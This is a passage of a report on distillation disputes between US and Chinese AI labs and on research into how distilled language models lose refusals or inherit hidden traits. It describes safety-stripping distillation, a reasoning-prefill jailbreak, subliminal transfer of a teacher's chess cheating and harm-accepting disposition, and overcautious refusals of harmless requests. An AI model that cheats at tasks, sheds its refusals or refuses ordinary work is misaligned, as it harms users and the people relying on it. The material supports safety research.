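| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | no | no |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no | no |

At most three of the twelve models were public when DeepSeek released R1, and four came out after June 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, because DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. This would explain much of the list, but not the dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, the same day as an experimental version of V3.2, so it could only have contributed to the finished V3.2, released that December.

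The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. They may again have meant an update to M2. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which is strange in an advisory about unauthorised access because OpenAI published that model's weights under a permissive licence.

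The agencies could have good evidence of distillation by DeepSeek and MiniMax and still have put together a careless list. But their mistakes are in claims that outsiders can check, which is a reason for caution about the rest, such as the claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy.

The agencies also repeated Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, had already mocked this idea, writing that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Xian left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was public before the export order. Nobody could pretrain a model of that size in two weeks, but a laboratory could collect several hundred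 thousand answers in that time and use them in the last stage of fine-tuning.

Anthropic's own report is a bigger problem for the accusation. Anthropic said that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. It described an attempt on Fable by Z.ai, which gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus instead. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish, but Anthropic, whose model Moonshot allegedly copied, has not publicly confirmed the accusation.

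### The replies from China

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in June. That article relied on Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was common in the industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months after the article appeared.

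The Chinese government has answered more fully. In July it rejected the accusation about K3 and said Chinese AI had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The day after the September advisory, the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted on them. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry did not discuss fake accounts. It made its statement a day before Anthropic's longer report, so it could not have been responding to the claim that Chinese companies had passed their customers' data to Claude, which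 was the headline in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

The ministry is right that Americans learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American laboratory that used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from Kimi, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from training on their models' answers. But training works the same way with or without permission, so if Kimi K2.5 picked up habits from Claude, Inkling could have picked up some of them from Kimi.

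Critics outside China mostly objected to the word "theft". Several AI experts quoted by Shen called the accusation against Moonshot "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. The copyright argument does not excuse everything in Anthropic's report, because breaking a contract or paying with a stolen credit card can be wrong for other reasons. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusations alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

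### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

A few hundred thousand good answers can matter a great deal at the right point in training. The total of 151 million exchanges is small compared with a pretraining set. At 2,000 tokens each, they would come to about 300 billion tokens, while leading developers now use tens of trillions. But DeepSeek reported fine-tuning R1 on only about 800,000 examples, so even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it in February could have been a useful addition.

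*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that such data helps most in preparing a model for reinforcement learning. The model must first produce some decent reasoning for the scoring system to reward, and examples from a frontier model are an efficient way to get it started. The essay nevertheless concludes that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing it would not hold the laboratories back very much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts a temporary setback for some of them. It predicts that independent laboratories would suffer most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

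Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, adds that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to be teachers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he suggests that they may be easier to distil from, because developers can modify them. A laboratory that lost access to Claude could distil from Qwen or Kimi instead. It would also be harder to tell how much of its model's ability came from American models, since the open-weight teacher might itself have been trained on Claude's outputs.

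Others think distillation matters more. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate abilities that Chinese laboratories develop with their own chips, data and staff from those they derive from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and distillation. They single out distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it would be relatively easy to stop. The public evidence supports this position better than the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development.

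The history of the gap does not show how much distillation narrowed it. By SCSP's approximate readings of an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the distillation campaigns with published figures took place in 2026, after the sharpest narrowing. The lead grew in 2025 even though, according to the agencies, several laboratories were already distilling. But undetected earlier distillation could have contributed to the narrowing, and the lead might have grown further without the 2025 campaigns. Laboratories with few chips could also catch up by replicating other companies' innovations, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses.

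Noah Lebovic has challenged the idea that a distilled model must be worse than its teacher. The day after the White House memorandum, he published results from a private test of whether models could find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. The test had ten scenarios, including an account takeover at a major American bank. The vulnerabilities were not public, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also did better than Opus 4.6, and a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop when compressed beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

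The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both outperformed GLM 5.1, and Lebovic doesn't claim that Chinese models had overtaken American ones. He also says the test doesn't represent the whole range of a model's abilities. It has only ten scenarios, and a model scores only if it completes the attack, so Opus 4.6 could have lost some points because it refused rather than because it lacked skill.

A student model can outperform its teacher. A laboratory can train the student on answers from several teachers, or start with distilled examples and continue with reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Reinforcement learning rewards any solution that works, including one the teacher would never have found. The scoring system usually checks only whether the program runs or the answer is right, so this later training does not specifically reward the student for keeping whatever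 caution it learned from the teacher.

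## Why refusals are often lost in distillation

A student model can lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests while it is learning to reproduce the teacher's answers, well before any reinforcement learning. In most experiments, the student complied with more harmful requests after this training, although a few students complied with fewer, and researchers have found several ways to limit the loss of refusals.

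### The training objective

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, write out the objective for a distiller who sees only the teacher's text. The distiller has a list of questions, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and the teacher's answers, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and adjusts the student's weights to minimise

L = −Σ log *q*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *q*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's whole answer, and the sum covers every question on the list. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this is the same loss as in pretraining, added up over the teacher's answers.

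Suppose the list has 25,000 programming questions and no requests for nerve-agent instructions. Two students that answer all the questions identically have the same L, even if one would refuse to give nerve-agent instructions and the other would provide them.

A few refusals in the data would teach the student very little. If 20 of the 25,000 answers were 30-token refusals and the rest averaged 500 tokens, refusals would make up about 0.005% of the text. The student would also need to see similar questions that the teacher answered, or it could not learn which ones to refuse.

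The student's reply about nerve agents therefore depends largely on how it behaved before distillation. A model that has only been pretrained refuses few requests to begin with. But many distillers start from an "instruct" model, which its developer has already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and distillation can weaken those refusals.

### How harmless answers erode existing refusals

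At each token, a training step raises the score of the token the teacher wrote and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the student gave it. Suppose the question is how to boil an egg. The student gives a probability of only 0.001 to words that begin a refusal, such as "I can't", so the step barely lowers their scores. But if the question is how to kill a Python process, an overcautious student might mistake this for violence and give those words a probability of 0.6. If the teacher answers the question, the step lowers their scores 600 times as much. The student uses the same weights for every question, so this may also make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

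*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports experiments close to this example. The researchers rewrote harmless instructions so that a safety-trained model would tend to refuse them, then fine-tuned it on the original, harmless answers. Three different models became much more willing to fulfil harmful requests, although the training data contained none. This happened only when the model was sufficiently inclined to refuse at first and had no superficial shortcut to learn, such as answering whenever a particular phrase appears. Questions about network security or toxic chemicals probably often meet the first condition, and a distiller who wants a capable model has good reasons to ask them.

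It is less clear what changes inside the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism by which a harmful request triggers a refusal, and that this explains why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore. If so, a student model could still recognise a harmful request but answer it.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) gives an example of this in s1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. The researchers measured two signals in the model's internal activity, one for compliance and one for how harmful it represented a request to be. The mathematics training greatly increased compliance. In a reasoning trace for one harmful request, the model showed some awareness of the danger at first, but as the trace went on, the harmfulness signal weakened, compliance rose, and the model produced harmful output.

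### A medical model copied for twelve dollars

Jahan and Sun tested the simplest form of distillation, in which the student sees only useful answers. They sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and randomly chose 25,000 of its answers to train the student, Meta's Llama 3 8B. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. The attack cost about $12 in total.

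They then gave the models 50 handwritten harmful requests, such as how to forge a medical licence or weaponise botulinum toxin. A classifier judged the student's output unsafe on 43 of them (86%), compared with 33 (66%) for Meditron and 23 (46%) for Llama before the training. The gap was smaller on 5,000 machine-generated harmful requests, where the unsafe rate was 65% for the student, 49% for Meditron and 48% for the original Llama. More distillation made the problem worse, at least initially. A student trained on 5,000 answers gave unsafe output on 76% of the handwritten requests, and one trained on 10,000 did so on 86%.

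The student, Llama, clearly became less safe, but the experiment is weak evidence about lost refusals. Llama had few refusals to lose, since it failed to refuse 78% of the handwritten requests before distillation and 94% after. Meditron was also a poor teacher of safety. It failed to refuse only 14% of the requests but gave unsafe answers to 66%, and these scores are hard to reconcile. Either the classifier flagged many harmless refusals as unsafe, or many of the "refusals" contained dangerous advice.

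The student also may not have copied much of Meditron. On harmless medical questions, its answers were less similar to Meditron's than the original Llama's were by one measure, and only slightly more similar by another. Jahan and Sun call the copy high-fidelity, which seems too generous.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek did this on a much larger scale when it released R1. It fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, including R1's reasoning, and published the weights. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom compared the distilled models with instruct versions of the same Qwen and Llama models. They used a Chinese-language benchmark with multiple-choice questions about spotting risky content, and risky questions that a model should refuse. Each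 cell below gives the instruct model's score, followed by the distilled model's.

| Model | Spotted risky content | Refused risky questions | Gave harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
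| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Four of the six distilled models got worse at spotting risky content. Qwen2.5-14B dropped the most, from 91.64% to 81.88%. All six got worse at recognising discrimination. Refusal rates changed much less, by at most 4.5 points, and four of the models gave fewer harmful answers. These results are some evidence against the idea that training breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing, although picking the discriminatory option in a multiple-choice test is a different skill from noticing that a request is dangerous.

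Llama-3.1-8B's score, by contrast, rose from 69.18% to 76.45%. The researchers suggest that the model had seen little Chinese in pretraining and learned more from DeepSeek's examples, so it may have understood the questions better. The smallest Qwen model, which specialised in mathematics and started with the lowest score, also improved. The researchers think the examples taught it some safety knowledge it had lacked.

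The comparison may also not show erosion. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a Huawei study of 32 open models, report that DeepSeek started the 14B and 32B students from Qwen's pretrained models, before any instruction training. If so, the 14B student didn't start from the instruct version that scored 91.64%, and the gap shows that R1's examples taught it less about safety than Alibaba's training taught the instruct version.

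DeepSeek started the 70B student from a Llama instruct model, so this is a better test of erosion. Li and colleagues ended harmful requests with text that imitated the start of a willing model's reasoning. This attack worked on 7.9% of requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, before distillation and on 58.6% afterwards. Their scoring makes reasoning models look somewhat less safe, because they counted a response as unsafe if the reasoning trace was harmful, even if the final answer was a refusal. They also give the 70B student's starting model as Llama 3.1, whereas the China Unicom team gives it as Llama 3.3. Two other students, based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, resisted the same attack better after distillation.

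Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* that distilled models can refuse too little on some prompts and too much on others. They compared distilled reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with their instruct versions. In a test with adversarial prompts, the safety score fell from 80% to 20% after distillation. Yet the distilled models refused to answer 32% of ordinary questions about whether an action was wrong, compared with 0.5% for the instruct models. They protected private data better, leaking it in 5% of cases instead of 22% when the prompt included examples of refusing. Counting refusals alone would not show that the distilled models had become worse at telling which requests to refuse.

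### Copying the refusals themselves

The obvious remedy is to ask the teacher harmful questions and train the student on its refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three small instruct models on its answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. o1-mini gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of these test prompts.

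| Student | Unsafe answers before training | After training on all of o1-mini's answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three student models got worse, although the data were supposed to make them safer. In repeat training runs with different random seeds, the losses in Gemma and Qwen were consistent, but the change in Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar result.

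The researchers attribute part of the loss to o1-mini's more sophisticated answers. When asked about a sensitive subject, o1-mini often explained some history or discussed the safe part of the question without giving dangerous details. An AI judge classified 33% of its answers as "boundary" cases of this kind and 57% as simple refusals. Training on a boundary answer makes the student more likely to begin engaging with a harmful request. o1-mini usually stops before the dangerous details, but a student with two billion parameters may learn to begin such answers without learning to leave those details out.

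Removing the boundary answers helped all three students. Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before this training, while Gemma remained less safe. The students still lost some mathematical ability. Llama's score on a school-level test fell from 70% to 61% after training on simple refusals, about as much as with the full data. The researchers see this as a sign of "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a narrow task overwrites older abilities, and they think it also weakened the students' original safety training.

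Some of the students' apparent safety had come from incompetence. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were garbled or irrelevant. Afterwards it produced fewer such answers, but unsafe ones increased by a similar amount. As its Swahili improved, the model became better at helping with all kinds of requests, including criminal ones.

### The format of the training text

The format of the training examples also affects how many refusals survive. Instruct models normally receive text in a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small students on 15,000 harmless instructions, with and without these markers. Half of the loss came from matching the dataset's answers and half from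 matching the teacher's full probability distribution, which API users rarely see.

The chat template made a large difference to Gemma-2-2B. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, it complied with 16% before distillation, 19% after distillation without the template and 51% after distillation with it. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 18% before distillation and 31% after distillation with the template, but its compliance hardly changed without it. Llama-3.2-3B became much less safe on HarmBench in both cases, though more so with the template. One plausible reason is that developers teach refusals in the chat format, so training on helpful answers in the same format interferes with them more directly.

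All three students followed ordinary instructions better when trained with the template, so a laboratory that wants a capable chatbot will probably use it.

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their results suggest that the teacher's format matters too. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench was 18% when only the student used the template, 17% when only the teacher did, and 51% when both did. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma in the chat format on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher, and its compliance rose to 53%. On this benchmark, training on ordinary helpful answers was enough to cause the loss of refusals, whoever wrote them.

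### Whether larger students would lose as much

Most of the students in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Apart from the largest R1 students, few have more than 14 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 200 times that many. Most researchers also trained with LoRA on a few tens of thousands of examples, far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the distillation disputes.

Larger students do not clearly stay safer after distillation. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the o1-mini experiment with larger students, unsafe answers rose by 8.4 points in a 13B Llama, 6.8 points in a 12B Gemma and only 0.9 points in a 14B Qwen. Model family seemed to matter more than size. The Huawei study also found no consistent relation between size and safety across its 32 models. But neither study tested a student close to the size of Kimi K3.

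More importantly, a leading laboratory keeps training the model after distillation. It might distil programming skills from Claude into a pretrained model, then add its own safety training and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "do not transfer" applies to a student model that sees only useful answers and gets no safety training afterwards. A finished Chinese model may still refuse dangerous requests because its own developer trained it to.

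### Teaching safety on purpose

The simplest deliberate way to restore refusals is to train the student on short, standard ones. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), this can work but may substantially weaken reasoning. It can also make a model refuse far too much. In *THINKSAFE* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues trained the 8B Llama student of R1 this way. Its harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 54% to under 1%, but it refused half of the harmless requests in a test of overcaution.

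Deliberative alignment also teaches the reasons for refusing. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the method. The developer gives a teacher reasoning model a harmful or harmless prompt, together with the relevant safety policy. The teacher writes a reasoning trace that applies the policy, followed by an answer. Another model filters out bad examples. The developer then trains the student to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so it has to learn to apply the policy without seeing it. Reinforcement learning often follows.

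In tests with seven teachers and six students, larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers but did not reliably produce safer students. A weak teacher could also make a student much less capable. When a 14B student was trained on the reasoning of a 1.5B model, its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by about half.

The students also kept some unsafe behavior from before the training. Given the same harmful prompt eight times, a student often gave mostly safe answers but one or two unsafe ones. The internal representations of the unsafe answers were closer to the original student's than those of the safe answers were. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose whichever of the eight answers was least similar to the original student's representations. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores in mathematics by about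 8% and in general knowledge by 11%.

Lee and colleagues propose ThinkSafe, a method that uses no outside teacher. They begin each harmful prompt with an instruction to refuse it because it is harmful. The student writes its own reasoning and refusal, and a safety classifier discards unsafe responses. They then fine-tune the student on the remaining responses and its ordinary answers to harmless prompts, leaving out the extra instruction.

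Their argument for this uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let *p* be the student's original distribution over answers to a prompt, *a* the probability that its answer passes the safety filter, and *p*⁺ the distribution of its answers that do pass. For any set of safe training answers with distribution *r*,

KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log *a* + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺)

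The first term is the minimum change needed to make the student safe. It is 0.69 if half of the student's answers are already safe, and 3.0 if only one in twenty is. The second term is zero only if the training answers have the same distribution as the student's own safe answers. A teacher with a different style makes the student change more than safety requires, which might explain why the student loses some reasoning ability. ThinkSafe's extra instruction also shifts the distribution somewhat, so its training answers to harmful prompts only approximate this ideal.

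Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with SafeChain and STAR-1, which both use a larger teacher. SafeChain trains on safety reasoning from R1, and STAR-1 trains on 1,000 carefully selected examples. The table gives the share of harmful answers on HarmBench and the average score on four reasoning tests.

| Safety training | Qwen3-4B: harmful answers | Qwen3-4B: reasoning | R1's 8B student: harmful answers | R1's 8B student: reasoning |
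|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 74.5% | 52.3% | 67.7% |
| SafeChain | 43.7% | 73.9% | 44.5% | 64.1% |
| STAR-1 | 33.7% | 74.6% | 21.3% | 64.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.6% | 77.2% | 27.1% | 67.6% |

Training on SafeChain made Qwen3-4B less safe, another case in which a teacher's safety examples backfired. STAR-1 worked best on R1's student but lowered its reasoning score by about three points. ThinkSafe did well on both, though its results may be slightly inflated because classifiers from the same family, Llama Guard 3, selected its training data and scored its answers. It also relies on safety knowledge the student already has. Lee and colleagues warn that it may not work on a pretrained model without safety training, the kind of model a laboratory building its own would start with.

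The training method can matter as much as the examples. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tried to make distilled students safer by first fine-tuning them on safe answers from a public dataset. This raised compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench from 21% to 60% in a Qwen student and from 9% to 64.5% in a Granite student. Many of the "safe" answers may have engaged with the request, as o1-mini's boundary answers did. They then tried direct preference optimisation with the same kind of prompts. This method shows the model a better and a worse answer and makes the better one relatively more likely, so unlike plain imitation, it includes an explicit example of what to avoid. Compliance fell to 7% in the Qwen student and 0.5% in the Granite student.

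Developers can also protect refusals during ordinary fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) keeps the model's confidence in a small set of safety-related tokens close to the original model's and leaves the other tokens largely free to change. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher to refuse nearly all requests, then used its signals in a targeted way to train students. The students became safer without copying the teacher's refusals of harmless requests.

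Increasing refusals does not require enormous amounts of data. The China Unicom team fine-tuned R1 and the six models distilled from it on about 50,000 examples, a mixture of safety instructions and ordinary reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by about 18 points, harmful answers fell by 1.5 points, and reasoning did not noticeably decline. The safety examples covered some of the same subjects as the benchmark, including discrimination and infringement of rights, so the improvement might be smaller for other kinds of harm.

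## Tendencies and flaws that students inherit

A student model learns few refusals from answers about programming, but it can learn other tendencies from training data that contains no obvious trace of them. Researchers have passed on a favourite animal, a willingness to risk injuring people and a habit of deleting files this way. The effect is strongest when teacher and student began as the same model. It is often weak or absent between different models, though one experiment that closely resembles ordinary distillation found a large effect between them too.

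### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the original experiment. The teacher is a language model with an added instruction such as "You love owls." The researchers ask it to continue a short list of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and it might reply with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. They throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts as the same model but never receives the instruction about owls. Afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal and brings up owls in answers to everyday questions.

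The result depends heavily on how the researchers train the student. Feng and colleagues used 25,800 number sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its weights, but 87% of the time when they used LoRA with as few added weights as possible. This is surprising, because training so few weights usually limits side effects. Adding more distinct examples also strengthened the preference. Some models hardly respond, including two Llama 3 students in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), although the researchers could roughly reconstruct the teacher's instruction from the same data.

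Subliminal learning can also transmit more worrying behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher to cheat at chess against a program it could not beat honestly, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students did so for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names.

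These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the French experiment with text alone, they needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the student answered in French at most 17% of the time.

### Why a shared starting point helps

A model's initialisation is the set of random values that developers give its weights before pretraining. Cloud and colleagues argued that subliminal learning works because teacher and student have the same initialisation and the same pretraining, and so begin with identical weights. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues proved that a single, sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever its subject, moves such a student towards the teacher.

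A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let the student's weights be *θ* and the teacher's be *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is the small change that gave the teacher its preference for owls. The same weights help to produce answers about numbers, so *δ* slightly alters those answers too. The difference between the two models' answers is roughly *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* records how much each part of the answer changes when each weight changes. Training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* is a small positive step size. The dot product of this step with *δ* is

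*δ* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*) = *η*‖*Jδ*‖²

which is never negative. The step therefore never leads away from the teacher, and it leads towards the teacher whenever the two models' answers differ.

A hypothetical model has only two weights, *a* and *b*. Its answer to a number question is *a* + *b*, and its score for owls is *b*. The teacher and student both start as copies of this model, with both weights at 0. Someone raises the teacher's *b* to 1, which also changes its number answer to 1. Training the student to answer 1 raises *a* and *b* equally, until each is 0.5. The student's score for owls is now 0.5, although its training included no questions about owls. In a different model, the score for owls might be *a* − *b*, and the same training would leave it at 0.

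*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar inside real models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, even when the question is about numbers. Training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in a similar direction. Reversing this part of the change removed over half of the student's new preference. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the preference often fails to pass between them.

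### The dispute over different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same when they trained a Qwen teacher to count letters. Training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised another Qwen model's counting accuracy from 27% to as much as 60%, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.8% before such training and 9.5% afterwards.

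Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that teacher and student must share an initialisation. They think the link between an animal and certain numbers is mostly an accident of the weights, and owes little to what the model learned from text, such as cats having nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights, which should obscure meaningful links and create more accidental ones, and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. With noise, the animal preference passed on 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. This is good evidence that shared accidental links matter. But teacher and student always had the same noise, so the experiment cannot rule out a weaker effect between models with different accidental links.

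In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find a weaker effect. They paired versions of Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, that differed in their initialisation, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They also paired Pythia with OLMo, which has a different architecture. They tried many training settings and counted a run as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gains below are relative to a matching control student, whose teacher had no preference.

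| Difference between teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (both the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Initialisation | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Initialisation and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer does not require a shared starting point, at least in these models, but having one helps a great deal. The medians overstate transfer between different models because they exclude the 81% to 86% of runs that failed. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often came after training so long that the student became worse at ordinary language.

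Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities for every token. In that setting, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can get these probabilities, unlike most API users.

Preferences also seem to pass from one model to another better through ordinary text than through numbers. In Feng and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions. The researchers remove every answer that seems to mention or favour the country, yet students from other model families trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference. Later work attributes this to faint hints that the filters missed. If so, phantom transfer is less mysterious than subliminal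 learning through numbers, but more relevant to commercial distillation, which mostly uses ordinary text.

### Two teachers and the same science questions

Tang and Yen tested whether correct answers to ordinary questions could change how a student treats risks to people, an effect they call imprinting. They first trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios. One scenario began "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding version learned to complete this by delaying the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting version learned to say that two percent was low enough to proceed.

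They measured the result with ManagerBench, which makes a model running an operation choose between its goal and people's safety. In one case, faster routes would halve a company's delivery times but create a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance, the share of such cases in which the model avoids the harmful option, was 51% for the original Qwen3-32B, 25% for the harm-accepting version and 56% for the harm-avoiding one. The training changed this disposition without much affecting how often the models refused harmful requests.

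The teachers then answered thousands of questions in science, technology and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, and took one correct answer to each question from each version. The datasets had identical questions and no harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen fine-tuned three smaller models on each dataset and measured their harm avoidance.

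| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The two altered teachers produced Qwen2.5 students that differed by 18.7, 23.2 and 27.7 points across three training runs. Qwen2.5 belongs to the same product line as the teacher but is a different base model. For IBM's Granite, the differences were 16.7, 18.6 and 23.5 points. The effect appeared in every run of both models, but its size varied. Ministral accepted harm so readily before training that even the harm-accepting teacher made it more cautious.

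Transfer also depends on the teacher. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with versions of Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, as teachers, the difference was about 14 points in Qwen2.5, 6 in Ministral and less than half a point in Granite. Ministral comes from the same company as Mistral-Small, so having the same developer does not guarantee strong transfer.

Some of the new caution was indiscriminate. ManagerBench includes cases in which only property is at risk, where a sensible manager would usually go ahead. The Qwen2.5 model went ahead in 94% of these cases before distillation and 85% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher. On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, neither altered teacher consistently produced the safer students.

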